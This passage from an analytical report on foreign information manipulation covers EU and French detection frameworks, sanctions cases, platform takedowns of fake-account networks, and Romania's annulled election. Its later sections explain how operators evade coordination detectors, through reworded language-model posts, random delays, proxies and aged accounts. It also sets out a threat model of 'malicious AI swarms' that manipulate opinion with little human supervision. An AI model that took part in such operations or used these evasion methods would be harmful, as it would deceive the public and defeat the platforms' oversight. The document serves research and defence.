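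She first classifies what she is recording. In the EEAS's vocabulary, each article is an observable and the burst of publication is an incident. If the network's other articles on the war served the same aim, they and this incident form a campaign. The network's lasting footprint of sites, accounts and habits is an information manipulation set. Analysts presume that one actor is behind a set even when they can't name that actor, and the EEAS warns against confusing the set with the actor. The warning applies here because an agency that sells its services can use one footprint for several clients.

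Next she describes the methods, using an open catalog called DISARM. *Influence Operations in Social Networks* (Pastor-Galindo, Nespoli and colleagues, 2025) explains that DISARM was formed in 2022 by merging two earlier catalogs and follows the design of ATT&CK, a widely used catalog of hackers' techniques. DISARM divides an operation into four phases containing 16 tactics and more than a hundred techniques.

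| Phase | DISARM tactic | What the LKM network did |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Target audience analysis | Chose a tone for each region's readers |
| Prepare | Develop content | Had Claude write or rewrite the articles |
| Prepare | Establish social assets | Opened an X account for each site and more than 250 others |
| Prepare | Establish legitimacy | Posed as local newsrooms with invented reporters |
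| Execute | Deliver content | Published the articles within three minutes |
| Execute | Maximize exposure | Linked articles to one another to rise in search results |
| Assess | Assess effectiveness | Nothing that outsiders could see |

Most of these rows would also fit an ordinary marketing campaign. The exceptions are the invented reporters and fake accounts, and a catalog entry doesn't show who was behind them. A study by Pastor-Galindo and colleagues illustrates the problem, although it had a different aim. It took 81 campaigns against elections and referendums between 2014 and 2024, which researchers had coded by hand from published reports, and grouped the techniques into seven strategies. Of the 80 campaigns that fit the scheme, 97.5 percent introduced a narrative, 66.2 percent distorted existing ones and 30 percent attacked critics. Seventy-four combined two or more strategies, and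 11 used the same combination of four. Because nearly every operator introduces a narrative, finding that technique in a campaign doesn't identify who ran it.

The third step puts the record into STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a data format that security teams use to exchange intelligence. STIX breaks an incident into objects. The single software installation behind the LKM sites becomes an infrastructure object, each web address a domain object, each DISARM technique an attack pattern, and LKM itself a threat actor. Other records link pairs of objects, for example to note that the campaign uses a technique or that the infrastructure consists of certain domains. Every object has an identifier and a date, and can have a confidence score from 0 to 100 and a marking that limits who may see it. An indicator contains a search pattern, such as `[domain-name:value = 'example.com']`,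 which another team's software can look for in its own data.

This structure lets the analyst record doubtful claims separately from solid ones. She can give a high score to the link between LKM and its sites, and a low score to a separate record linking LKM to an unknown paying client.

Finally, the French analyst shares the file. Information sharing and analysis centers, or ISACs, began in the United States in the late 1990s, when banks and other industries needed a way to warn one another of attacks. In 2023 the EEAS announced plans for an ISAC for influence operations, and research and fact-checking groups now cooperate through the FIMI-ISAC. Governments have their own channel, the EU's Rapid Alert System. Suppose a fact-checker in Lithuania loads the LKM file into OpenCTI, an open-source program that stores STIX records and draws them as a network. She now knows which local articles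 to distrust, and she finds two more sites on the same installation and sends them back to the French analyst.

Sharing files also spreads mistakes. If the first analyst wrongly lists a genuine local newspaper, every partner who imports the file repeats the error. Later reports may then cite one another as though several teams had reached the same conclusion independently.

### France's agency and its limits

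National governments hold much of the detection capacity. France created VIGINUM, its agency against foreign digital interference, in July 2021 and placed it under the secretariat that advises the prime minister on defense and national security. The founding decree sets four conditions for a case. A foreign state or other foreign entity must be involved, directly or indirectly. The claims must be manifestly inaccurate or misleading. Their distribution must be deliberate, massive, and either artificial or automated. Finally, the claims must be capable of harming the nation's fundamental interests.

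The French test is narrower than the EU's because it depends partly on whether the content is true. An operation that spread accurate documents through fake accounts would count as FIMI, but under the French test VIGINUM would have to show that the presentation misled people. This requirement gives innocent publishers somewhat more protection, but it also gives operators a reason to stick to true stories.

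A second decree, from December 2021, governs how VIGINUM handles data. VIGINUM is not an intelligence service and can't intercept private messages, so it works from public material. As first written, the decree allowed automated collection only from platforms with more than five million visitors a month in France, prohibited facial and voice recognition, and required deletion within months. A committee on ethics and science, led by a member of France's highest administrative court, oversees the work. These rules limit what the agency can detect. It may not see an operation that starts in a closed chat group or on a small forum until the story reaches a large platform.

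Within those limits, VIGINUM has produced evidence that others can check, such as its finding that the partnerships claimed by the Stop News operation were probably fictional. It has since tracked the Russian operation Storm-1516. Other governments are studying the model. EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026) mentions an OECD report on how the Netherlands could build a similar unit, with France, Lithuania and Sweden as examples.

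The European Commission wants to connect these national teams. In November 2025 it presented the European Democracy Shield, a package of measures on elections, media and foreign interference. At its core is a European Centre for Democratic Resilience, meant to bring together existing national and EU bodies. Participation is voluntary, so a government friendly to Moscow can stay out, and the center's value will depend on how much evidence governments share. The EEAS describes itself as the "sword" that complements the shield.

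### What the diplomatic service counted

The EEAS recorded 540 incidents in 2025, involving 10,500 channels and about 43,000 pieces of content. Ukraine was the target in 112 incidents, France in 107, Moldova in 94 and Germany in 71. Russian operators targeted elections in six countries, including Côte d'Ivoire. Nearly half of the incidents were responses to particular events, mostly votes, protests and breaking news.

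AI appeared in 147 incidents, or 27 percent, up from 41 the year before. Operators used it to write and translate articles, clone voices and make images, including some of a ruined Germany before that country's election. In her foreword, Kaja Kallas, who heads the EEAS as the EU's High Representative for foreign affairs, calls the growth exponential, but two yearly figures aren't enough to establish that. The count also depends on analysts noticing AI, which is easy in a clumsy deepfake but usually not in a competent translation, so the true share could well be higher. The report found much of the material poor and genuine engagement low, and noted that ordinary viewers could easily recognize some of the AI videos as fake.

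The EEAS calls its sample selective and unrepresentative, and the sample doesn't cover every region or language. Of the recorded content, 88 percent came from X, partly because X has many fake networks and partly because its data is easier to get than most rival platforms' data. Smith and colleagues report that tighter limits on platform data in 2024 and 2025 made outside investigation harder.

The EEAS attributed fewer incidents than the report's tone suggests. It attributed 29 percent to Russia and 6 percent to China and left the other 65 percent unattributed, although Kallas writes that "we know who our enemies are". It says the unattributed incidents show signs of coordination with Russian or Chinese networks. It classified 86 percent of the roughly 3,000 channels that appeared most often as "state-aligned", a label for covert channels that it hasn't tied to any government. The label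 covers fake newspapers, but it could also cover a sincere blogger who keeps reposting Russian stories, and the totals don't show how often that happens.

The totals for incidents and channels also don't show whether sharing has made detection faster, because neither measures time. The EEAS says that a hub it launched in 2025 to monitor FIMI enables faster responses, but that describes the hub's purpose and isn't a measurement. For 2024, EUvsDisinfo, the EEAS's project for exposing Russian disinformation, reported 505 incidents and about 38,000 channels. The drop to 10,500 channels, in a year when incidents rose, may reflect a change in the operations or in what analysts tracked. A proper test would measure the time between an operation's first post and the first alert, and compare incidents in which a partner had already shared indicators with those in which nobody had. STIX records contain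 the dates needed for this.

### Who did it, and how sure

Smith and colleagues divide the evidence for attribution into three kinds. Technical evidence consists of traces such as domain registrations, server addresses and payments. Behavioral evidence concerns methods, including those in the DISARM catalog. Contextual evidence covers the message, its timing and who benefits. Any of these can come from public sources, a company's private data or secret intelligence. Smith and colleagues consider technical evidence relatively objective, but think that high confidence also requires the other two kinds.

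An attribution can also stop at different points. It may identify only the country an operation ran from, or it may also name an organization, show that the organization acted for a government, and identify the people who did the work. Smith and colleagues therefore use two scales, one for the analyst's confidence and one for the state's involvement, which has terms such as "state-encouraged", "state-shaped" and "state-coordinated". They applied both to a campaign about corruption in Ukraine and concluded with high confidence that it fell between state-shaped and state-coordinated, which tells an official much more than the phrase "Russian campaign" in a press release.

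In these terms, the evidence that one operator ran all the LKM sites is technical and strong, but the evidence about its clients is almost entirely contextual.

As a further step, investigators make a legal and ethical assessment of whether naming someone is proportionate and lawful. They may decide against it, for instance to protect a secret source. Smith and colleagues expect organizations linked to Russia's influence apparatus to challenge more decisions to name someone in court, and want the evidence to be ready.

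Contextual evidence has a weakness when the suspect is an individual expressing opinions. Many people repeat a government's arguments because they believe them, and their posts can look the same as those of someone the government pays.

### Sanctions on individuals

The legal basis for the sanctions is the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2024/2643* (2024). As amended, it covers people who carry out, support, benefit from or facilitate Russian government actions that threaten democracy, the rule of law, stability or security. The law professor Bernhard Wegener describes the procedure in Verfassungsblog's *The EU Sanctions against Jacques Baud* (2026). The member governments decide unanimously and in private, without hearing the person beforehand. Once the EU's Official Journal publishes the name, banks must freeze the person's assets, nobody may give the person money or other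 economic resources, and member states must refuse the person entry and transit. In October 2026 the list held 80 people and 20 organizations, according to Swissinfo's *EU extends sanctions against Jacques Baud*. The Council has also made information manipulation a ground for sanctions over Belarus, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council extends scope of sanctions regime to cover hybrid activities* (2025).

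Some entries describe the kind of operation that the FIMI system was built to catch. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/2572* (2025) listed John Dougan, a former deputy sheriff from Florida who fled to Russia in 2016. The stated grounds, which concern hidden control, infrastructure and sponsorship, are that he runs CopyCop, a network of fake news sites that imitate real outlets and publish AI-generated deepfakes, that he supports Storm-1516, and that official and independent reports link him to Russian military intelligence.

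The same decision added Jacques Baud, a retired Swiss army colonel and former intelligence analyst who lives in Brussels. His three-sentence entry describes him as a regular guest on pro-Russian television and radio and a "mouthpiece for pro-Russian propaganda". It gives one example, his alleged claim that Ukraine orchestrated its own invasion to join NATO, and concludes that he has engaged in information manipulation. All of the stated evidence is contextual. The entry doesn't allege a fake account, a payment or an instruction from Moscow, and it doesn't use the word "coordinated".

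Hüseyin Doğru, a German-Turkish journalist in Berlin, falls somewhere between the two. He founded the media company behind RED, a group of video channels with a mostly German audience. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/2019* (2025), which revised his entry, alleges close financial and organizational connections between RED and Russian state propaganda bodies, with staff moving from one to the other. Such ties would be serious evidence, but the entry gives no names, sums or dates. Most of the other allegations concern content and protest coverage. The entry accuses RED of spreading false information to create discord, disseminating the narratives of groups such as Hamas, and coordinating with occupiers of a German university to publish images of their vandalism.

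Doğru denies the accusations. Butylin (2026) reports in *ЕС продолжает “охоту на ведьм”* that Doğru acknowledges having worked for Redfish, a project that received funding from the Russian video agency Ruptly, and says he left after the invasion of Ukraine. The article first appeared in the Berliner Zeitung. The version cited here is a translation by InoSMI, a Russian state outlet with an interest in the story, which ran it under a headline about an EU "witch hunt".

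The consequences are severe for anyone who lives in the EU, though presumably lighter for Dougan, who is in Moscow. Doğru may draw €506 a month, and bianet's *EU strips journalist Hüseyin Doğru of livelihood over pro-Palestine reporting* notes that people who give him money or food risk up to ten years in prison under German law. His wife could use her own account again only after an administrative court in Cologne issued an urgent order. Baud can't lawfully travel home to Switzerland, which hasn't adopted these sanctions, because he would have to cross EU territory. He had access to his Belgian account from mid-March to the end of June 2026. Belgium granted a new exemption in early October, but he still couldn't reach the money by the middle of the month.

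The EU's defense is partly procedural. Kallas (2026), in a letter to members of the European Parliament, writes that the Council publishes its reasons, provides the open-source evidence on request and reviews each listing, and that anyone on the list can go to court. She adds that advance notice would let people move their assets, and that freezing assets leaves property rights unaffected. The argument against advance notice is persuasive at the start of a freeze, but not once the accounts are frozen. The claim about property rights is hard to reconcile with a pensioner being unable to draw his pension.

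According to Butylin, who cites the written submissions in Doğru's case before the EU's General Court (T-429/25), the Council argues that it doesn't have to prove current links to the Russian government because indirect support is enough. It relies on the EEAS's definition of FIMI as mostly legal conduct. It also argues that the presumption of innocence is no obstacle because sanctions are preventive, and that sanctions don't directly affect press freedom because they only freeze assets and restrict travel. The Council is thus using a definition that the EEAS wrote for analysts in a legal case against a journalist, where the lawfulness of his conduct is no defense.

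The claim about press freedom has also become harder to defend. EU DisinfoLab reports that Arcom, the French media regulator, has told Meta, Telegram and X that users in France must no longer be able to see accounts belonging to Russian outlets and people on the EU's sanctions lists. A sanctioned person can therefore lose an audience as well as income.

Wegener thinks the allegations against Baud are at least partly accurate and the claim about Ukraine misleading, but he regards the claim as an opinion that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects. He mainly objects that the Council never explains how Baud's statements are connected to anything the Russian government did. Baud says he has never received money from Russia, and Wegener notes that he has apparently stayed off Russian media since the invasion. If repeating an argument that is convenient for Russia counts as support, critics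 of EU policy can't know in advance which of their statements will count.

Ninon Colneric, a former judge at the EU's Court of Justice, and the international lawyer Alina Miron had reached a similar view before Baud's listing. They wrote *Legal Opinion* (Colneric and Miron, 2025) for two members of the European Parliament who oppose the sanctions. The *Open Letter on EU Sanctions and Fundamental Rights* quotes their conclusion that "the EU has crossed the Rubicon".

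Earlier rulings partly support each side. In 2022 the General Court upheld the EU's ban on RT France, relying heavily on the Russian leadership's control of the channel, and in *A2B Connect and Others v Council* (2025) it dismissed another challenge to broadcasting bans. In 2017 it upheld sanctions on Dmitry Kiselev, the head of a Russian state news agency, but held that "supporters" of propaganda must remain a narrow, objectively defined group. Wegener argues that a retired analyst without a state post falls outside that group.

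Baud asked the General Court in March 2026 to annul his listing. In October the Council renewed it for a year. It replaced the reference to Ukraine in the grounds with one to democracy but kept the specific allegations. Swissinfo reports that the EU gave no reason for the change. Doğru said the same month that the Council had also refused to remove him from the list.

The court has already dismissed one closely related case. The EU listed Xavier Moreau, a French former officer who runs the website Stratpol, on the same day as Baud and on almost identical grounds, including the claim about Ukraine and NATO. *EU General Court finds Moreau's delisting application is out of time* (Lester, 2026) reports that he filed his challenge too late, so the judges did not decide whether a "mouthpiece" can lawfully lose access to his bank account.

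## Social media takedowns of fake account networks

A social media company can remove an influence operation from its own service without a court order, a vote of governments or even a suspect's name. Facebook, Twitter and Google adopted this approach after the 2016 US election, and for a few years they disclosed a good deal about what they removed. Some of that disclosure has since stopped, and AI has made fake account networks harder to detect.

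### How behavior became the test

Before 2016, the large platforms generally had no clear rules against covert influence operations and no team to stop them. They did have spam filters, which often judge an account by its conduct rather than its message. *The Accidental Origins, Underappreciated Limits, and Enduring Promises of Platform Transparency Reporting* (François and douek, 2021) describes how the companies improvised from there.

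In 2017, under pressure from Congress, Facebook published some of what it knew about the Internet Research Agency, the Saint Petersburg company behind the Louisiana chemical hoax. It shared about 450 accounts with Twitter, which matched 22 of them to accounts on its own service. In April 2018 Facebook removed more of the agency's pages and said it did so only because the agency controlled them. This rule works only when the operator is known, so another company could have kept identical pages up until someone identified it.

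That July, Facebook introduced the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" for groups of accounts or pages that work together to mislead others about who they are or what they are doing. The policy let investigators act against a network before they knew its sponsor and without judging whether its political claims were true. Publishing details about the accounts raised few privacy concerns because most of them were fake. Action against foreign interference also drew fewer complaints of censorship than action against domestic speech.

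### Meta's rule in practice

Meta, Facebook's parent company, removes a network when its operators coordinate and use false identities to mislead people, regardless of what they post or which country they live in. It takes down the whole network at once, including its ads, and keeps removing accounts the same operators use to try to return.

Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a network that fact-checking could not have exposed. ANO Dialog, an organization founded by Moscow's city government, worked with a Russian public relations firm on the network, which had 69 Facebook accounts, 58 pages, 3 groups and 14 Instagram accounts. In the United States, the network placed flattering articles about Kirill Dmitriev, a Russian presidential representative, on news sites that publish stories for money. It also ran surveys asking whether Americans viewed him positively and promoted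 genuine Reuters and Politico articles about him. Because the Reuters article was genuine, checking it would not have given a moderator a reason to remove it.

Another Russian network, aimed at Hungary's 2026 election, used only six accounts and four pages. Its operators had opened some of the pages months earlier and filled them with ordinary news. Just before the campaign, they renamed the pages, which had about 15,200 followers, at the same time. Meta removed the network before the vote, which is a good result on detection, but the operators had already had time to build an audience.

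Facebook has also applied the rule to democracies. It removed a network run by people associated with the French military, which targeted Mali and the Central African Republic. Politico then revealed that the French government had been emailing Facebook evidence of Russia's campaigns in Africa. François and douek worry that governments will use such tips to get their rivals' operations removed. Removals prompted by tips don't appear in Facebook's published counts of government requests, because the platform makes them under its own rules and not under a legal order.

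Outsiders can't easily tell where companies draw the line between influence operations and spam. Facebook disclosed two American networks, one linked to the conservative group Turning Point USA and one to the political operative Roger Stone. Neither appeared in Twitter's or Google's disclosures, although both campaigns had spread across platforms. Google and Twitter disclosed a Chinese operation, Spamouflage, that was missing from Facebook's reports as of 2021. A company that classes a network as an influence operation is expected to describe it publicly, but if it classes the same network as spam, it only adds to a very large total. The company can therefore choose how much scrutiny to attract. By August 2021 Facebook had disclosed 157 operations, Google 65, Twitter 38 and Reddit 3, and outsiders can't tell how much of the difference comes from the companies' definitions.

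### What outside researchers added

Facebook first announced takedowns one at a time, then moved to monthly reports in March 2020. Twitter released more detail. In October 2018, it opened an archive of accounts and posts from operations it could reliably tie to a state, which would have excluded a private firm's campaign for a candidate. Some details were scrambled in the public version, but researchers could request the full version.

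Twitter's public archive of removed accounts allowed outsiders to find mistakes. In 2019, after an independent researcher noticed an inconsistency, Twitter admitted that it had wrongly linked 228 accounts to Russia and said it now thought they were Venezuelan. By contrast, platforms never released detailed data on the Russian operation against the 2017 French election, so French researchers had no examples to study before the 2022 vote.

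Publicity can also benefit the people running an influence operation. Around the 2018 US midterms, the Internet Research Agency appeared to want its campaign exposed, and boasted in an online manifesto that it decided who won American elections. A takedown announcement that doesn't indicate how large an audience the network reached helps spread that kind of claim.

The Stanford Internet Observatory, a university research group, published more than 70 analyses of takedowns and influence operations between 2019 and 2024, including one of an operation by contractors linked to the Pentagon. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, DiResta (2026) describes how platforms and researchers divided the work during her years there. Platforms could see login patterns and devices, and decided what to remove. The researchers could follow an operation from one platform to another, judge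 whether the evidence supported the company's attribution, and ask whether anyone had paid attention to the operation.

On October 26, 2022, shortly before the US midterms, Twitter (now X) gave researchers the posts of six networks it had removed, three with technical links to China and three to Iran. In *Assessing Inauthentic Networks Commenting on the US Midterms*, DiResta, Cryst and colleagues (2022) found that 592,333 of the 705,864 tweets, or 84 percent, had no likes. That figure may understate engagement, because the networks also retweeted heavily and retweets rarely collect likes of their own. Even so, genuine Americans dominated the conversations that the networks tried to join.

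The total includes two exceptions. One was an Iran-linked network of 16 accounts that wrote under 4 percent of the tweets but collected about 1.36 million likes. It had joined circles of anti-Trump activists who follow one another back and share each other's posts, and one of its personas gained more than 24,000 followers.

The other exception, 10Votes, had only five Twitter accounts, the best known of which posed as a progressive advocacy group. It endorsed candidates down to county commissioner, and one of them, in Texas, shared the endorsement on his Facebook page. An account belonging to Senate candidate John Fetterman thanked it for its support. A Washington television station quoted one of its tweets, and real organizations listed it as a partner in a voting rights campaign. The researchers also found an apparent sister account on Reddit that was very active and seemed to moderate a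 political forum. Twitter's data alone would have shown a group with 2,244 followers, and removing it from Twitter left the Reddit account running.

Some operators' English gave them away. The operator of a China-linked account posed as a Floridian and asked local organizers how to join an abortion rights rally, then backed out, saying "I was told to go on a business trip tomorrow". A current language model would have helped with the grammar.

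DiResta and colleagues were cautious about attribution because they couldn't see Twitter's technical evidence and a skilled operator can fake a location. An Iranian address also doesn't establish that the Iranian state was involved.

### What platforms publish in 2026

| Company | How often it reports | What it discloses |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Twice a year | Numbers of accounts, pages and followers, ad spending, sample posts, and indicators on GitHub, a code-sharing site |
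| Google | Quarterly | A sentence or two on each operation, usually with the number of YouTube channels, the language and the political slant |
| TikTok | Monthly disclosures as of September 2025, plus reports under the EU's disinformation code | Covert influence operations and removals of fake accounts and engagement |
| X | One announcement in August 2026, its first in years | The estimated size of a network and a summary of some posts |

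Meta switched from monthly to quarterly reports in 2022, and its own list of publications has a gap between May and December 2025. The report labeled "second half" of 2026 came out in August and mostly covers the first half of the year, so readers may learn of a network months after its removal. Investigators elsewhere can still use the published indicators to search their own platforms for the same domains.

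Google closes large numbers of channels but publishes little about each. In May 2026 it closed 5,090 YouTube channels in one continuing investigation into operations linked to China. Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026) also lists 157 channels linked to the United States that supported one American political party and criticized another, without naming either. Many entries give no country of origin. The Asia Business Daily's *Google Shuts Down 449 Korean Political YouTube Channels over 'Opinion Manipulation'* (2026) reports that Google closed 367 of that quarter's 449 Korean channels in May, ahead of local elections, and that some had backed the government and others had attacked it. Korean voters can't tell from Google's entries who ran the channels or whether any belonged to sincere activists.

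The bulletin does at least cover domestic campaigns, which earlier attention to Russia had overshadowed. TikTok began publishing separate takedown reports in 2024, and most of the operations it had removed that year were also domestic, coming from the same country as their audience (The Boston Globe, 2024).

X's announcement covered about 200,000 accounts that it suspected were Chinese, 200 of which had posted about American AI and energy policy. DiResta's rule for such numbers is that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact". Outsiders can't judge the impact without seeing the posts.

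Platforms seldom tell people that they saw posts from fake accounts. In January 2018 Twitter notified about 1.4 million users who might have engaged with the Internet Research Agency's accounts. Facebook and Tumblr also tried such notices, but by 2021 no major platform sent them routinely. François and douek found no public explanation of why the practice ended.

### Finding accounts that act together

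Platforms can detect coordination because unrelated people rarely do the same thing at the same moment repeatedly. If two strangers each post once a day, at a random time in a 16-hour waking day, the chance that they post within ten seconds of each other on a given day is about 1 in 2,880. A million accounts form about 500 billion possible pairs, and on average fewer than one of those pairs should post that close together five times in a month by chance.

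Thousands of real people post in the second after a goal, and a popular news article may reach millions, so investigators discount busy moments and common links and give more weight to rare ones. Two accounts that share the same obscure website every morning count as more similar than two that share the BBC. An analyst connects every pair of accounts whose similarity passes a threshold and examines the resulting clusters.

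Text is the easiest signal to use and now the easiest to evade. A program can count the word sequences that two posts share, which works well against operators who paste the same slogan into 300 accounts but fails when a language model words every post differently. Comparing meaning instead catches more real people, because sincere supporters of a policy also say roughly the same thing. Timing is only slightly harder to disguise, since an operator can easily add random delays. Shared links remain a useful signal despite rewording and delays if the operation aims to send readers to particular sites, but not if it aims only to change the tone of an argument.

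Infrastructure is harder to disguise because accounts need devices, internet connections, phone numbers and sometimes a way to pay for ads. When Meta removed the pages of the International Burke Institute, the fake think tank that OpenAI also exposed, it could see that the operators had paid for about $6,400 of ads, mostly in dollars, euros and Guatemalan quetzales. Outsiders never see such records, so it is harder to hold platforms accountable for takedowns based on their strongest evidence. Operators try to avoid detection by using proxy servers, clean devices and old accounts they have bought. Meta found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts in Pakistan that it believes someone was letting age for later use.

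The pattern of which accounts support which others is also informative. An Israeli influence-for-hire network used clusters of automated accounts to promote a small set of main accounts, an arrangement its operators called "Mother-Child". The automated accounts posted AI-written comments that fit each post they answered, but varying the wording did not hide the arrangement.

Every network in Meta's August report used generative AI in some form, and Meta found them all through behavior, technical traces and network analysis. Meta concludes that behavioral detection still works, but its evidence is limited because the report covers only networks it caught. Operators are also adjusting. Pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X cut their posting by about half between 2024 and 2026 and spread it out more, according to a Two Six Technologies analysis summarized in VPN Central's *Russian and Chinese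 Influence Networks Use AI to Look More Human Online*.

### 9,000 fakes and 9,900 people

False alarms remain a problem even if 1 in 100 accounts is fake, rather than the 1 in 1,000 assumed earlier. On a platform with 1,000,000 accounts, 10,000 of them fake, a detector that catches 90 percent of the fakes finds 9,000. If it also wrongly flags 1 percent of the 990,000 real users, that adds 9,900 accounts. About 48 percent of the 18,900 flagged accounts are then fake.

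A second check helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. Running the 18,900 accounts through another, independent detector with the same error rates would leave 8,100 fakes and 99 real people. But the signals usually overlap. Members of a tenants' union who agree to post the same petition at noon will fail both the link test and the timing test for the same innocent reason. Because platforms remove whole networks, a mistake can silence the entire union.

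On October 17, 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of the No Kings coalition, which opposes President Trump, for about 90 minutes at the height of the coalition's day of protest. Its administrators couldn't get back in for several hours. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026) reports that Meta first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. A day later, Meta said that its security systems had detected a Claude tool reading profiles and hashtags in bursts, and that the automated response had been wrong. Meta hadn't accused the coalition of running fake accounts, but software that detects abnormal activity is likely to flag a protest movement on its busiest day.

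Meta estimated in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that about one in ten pieces of content it removed, across all its rules, was removed by mistake. By June 2026, language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of its review requests. Meta says the models make 13 percent fewer errors than human reviewers. Constantin (2026) notes in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that users whom the software has misjudged can often appeal only to more AI.

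Presidential candidates can get better treatment. Wallace reports that after a dispute in Brazil's electoral court, Meta listed 17 measures, including having a person check any automated limits on the candidates' advertising accounts within two hours. The retired teacher who reposts the tap water story would have no such assurance of human review.

### The swarm argument

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, expect fake networks to outgrow this kind of detection. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content, adapt to people's reactions in real time, need little human supervision and can work across platforms.

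Schroeder and colleagues think that cost and slow experimentation held back influence operations run by people. On Twitter in 2016, 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of the Internet Research Agency's content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. A swarm of AI personas could map a community, give each persona a suitable voice, test many versions of a message and spread the ones that work, day and night. It would mainly create a false impression of agreement. People take cues from what their peers seem to believe, and a crowd's judgment is only valuable if its members have judged independently. One operator running a thousand personas with different voices would destroy that independence, even if the personas never made a false claim that could be checked.

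Labor may not have been the main constraint in 2016, however. If most people never saw the content because they didn't follow such accounts, a swarm has to win their attention as well as write better posts. Schroeder and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which language models shifted deeply held beliefs, but the participants had agreed to read what the models wrote. The argument is stronger for personas that join existing communities, as the anti-Trump accounts of 2022 did by hand.

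In October 2026 Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, a partly overlapping group, were more cautious about the present. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), they see no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale, and they expect mixed teams of people and AI to come first. They propose a testable definition of a swarm as several agents with persistent roles that coordinate, adapt and divide the work. The crude Iranian and Chinese campaigns that Frenkel and colleagues described already had agents coordinating their messages, but they would count as swarms only if the agents also adapted and divided tasks on their own.

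Researchers therefore have few real swarms on which to test a detector. The closest test so far involved fake accounts that support Russia or China. Odessa Journal reports that a machine-learning system was 86 percent accurate and found 83 percent of the fakes. If the test set held equal numbers of real and fake accounts, the system wrongly flagged about 11 percent of the real ones. At those rates, on the platform with a million accounts, it would find 8,300 fakes and wrongly flag almost 109,000 real people. Investigators could use it to find leads, but nobody should use it to delete accounts automatically.

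Platforms also struggle with much simpler fakes. NATO StratCom COE, the NATO-linked center that co-published the attribution report by Smith and colleagues, bought fake comments on ads and counted how many arrived. After 72 hours, Instagram had received 340 percent of the expected number, X about 25 percent, YouTube 21 percent and TikTok none. Facebook also resisted fairly well. Low counts may reflect sellers who never sent the comments as well as platforms that blocked them. The Instagram result is still hard to reconcile with Meta's confidence in its behavioral detection, particularly since Facebook, which Meta also owns, did much better.

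### An observatory for influence operations

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues propose continuously monitoring live traffic for unlikely patterns of coordination, with public audits of the detectors. Users could choose to see a label on posts that probably come from an AI swarm. Researchers would stress-test the detectors on simulated networks of AI agents. Platforms are reluctant to act because fake activity inflates the engagement figures they earn money from, so regulators could threaten to remove companies that don't comply from app stores or advertising markets.

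An AI Influence Observatory, a network of universities, nongovernmental organizations and international bodies, would sit above the individual platforms. Its members would agree on common standards of evidence, combine technical signals with journalism and whistleblowers' accounts, and give approved researchers a secure place to study limited, privacy-protecting data. An impartial international body could examine claims about serious cross-border incidents and publish verified reports, which regulators could use as evidence for penalties.

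Much of the observatory's work would revive, on a larger scale, what Twitter's archive and the Stanford group did until politicians and litigants attacked such research. The observatory would be harder for one government to shut down, but it would depend on the same companies for data. Voluntary disclosure has a poor record, since François and douek found that the platforms that disclosed the most also took the most blame. Researchers in the EU now have a legal right to some platform data, so a European branch of the observatory would start with better access than an American one.

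Schroeder, Cha and colleagues also want companies to disclose promptly when they flag an account for coordinated inauthentic behavior, and to have a process for correcting mistakes. The observatory would need such a process even more, because a protest movement can recover from a 90-minute suspension much more easily than from an international report that calls its members bots.

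## Romania's annulled election and the Digital Services Act

Meta and Google decide for themselves which fake networks to look for and how much to publish about them. In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to reduce the risks their services pose to elections, and the European Commission can fine them if they don't. The Act had applied to these platforms for about 15 months when a suspected influence operation on TikTok led Romania's Constitutional Court to annul a presidential election.

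### Twelve days

At the start of November 2024, polls put Călin Georgescu, an anti-Western nationalist running without a party, below 1 percent. By November 20–21 he had reached 10.6 percent. On November 24 he won the first round with 22.94 percent, more than two million votes, and was due to face the liberal Elena Lasconi in a runoff on December 8.

The European Court of Human Rights' *Călin Georgescu against Romania* (2025) describes what happened next. On November 28 Romania's Supreme Council of National Defense announced that TikTok had given one candidate, whom it did not name, massive exposure and preferential treatment. The Constitutional Court ordered a recount and confirmed the result on December 2. Two days later President Klaus Iohannis declassified the notes the security services had prepared for the council. On December 6 the Constitutional Court, acting on its own initiative,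 unanimously annulled the whole election. By then Romanians abroad had cast as many as 37,000 runoff votes, according to OSW (2024), a research institute in Warsaw.

Courts had annulled presidential votes before, as Austria's did in 2016 over leaked early results and the counting of postal ballots. The Romanian court objected to the campaign and found no fault with the ballots or the count. *The Second Round that Wasn't* (2024), a lawyer's analysis on Verfassungsblog, calls the decision "extreme and deeply concerning", partly because the same judges had upheld the vote four days earlier.

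Romanians voted again in May 2025, after the authorities had refused Georgescu's candidacy. George Simion of the nationalist party AUR led the first round but lost the runoff to Nicușor Dan, a pro-EU independent who won 53.8 percent.

### What the services alleged

The Romanian Intelligence Service's *Note No. 1 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024) describes a network of 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active two weeks before the vote. Of these, 797 dated from as early as 2016 and had done almost nothing until November 11. The accounts did not share internet addresses, which the analysts took as a sign of deliberate technique. But 25,000 separate supporters would also have separate addresses, and the note doesn't explain how the analysts arrived at the figure of 25,000.

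TikTok's figures were much smaller. It found 1,183 accounts that used the hashtag #CG11 in all their videos. Of these, 76 existed only to promote Georgescu, and most of the others belonged to real people who posted voluntarily. Another 83 accounts left 2,912 comments in a fixed pattern of emoji and the candidate's name, and Georgescu's official account wrote 23 percent of those. A Telegram channel named Propagator, which had 1,088 subscribers on election day, told supporters what to post and how to alter a video so that TikTok would treat it as original. The 76 accounts might have qualified for removal under Meta's rule on coordinated inauthentic behavior. The volunteers also coordinated, but they weren't hiding who they were.

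The allegations about money had stronger evidence. TikTok confirmed that a user called "bogpr", the Romanian Bogdan Peșchir, paid $381,000 in the month before the vote to accounts promoting Georgescu. Georgescu had declared zero campaign spending.

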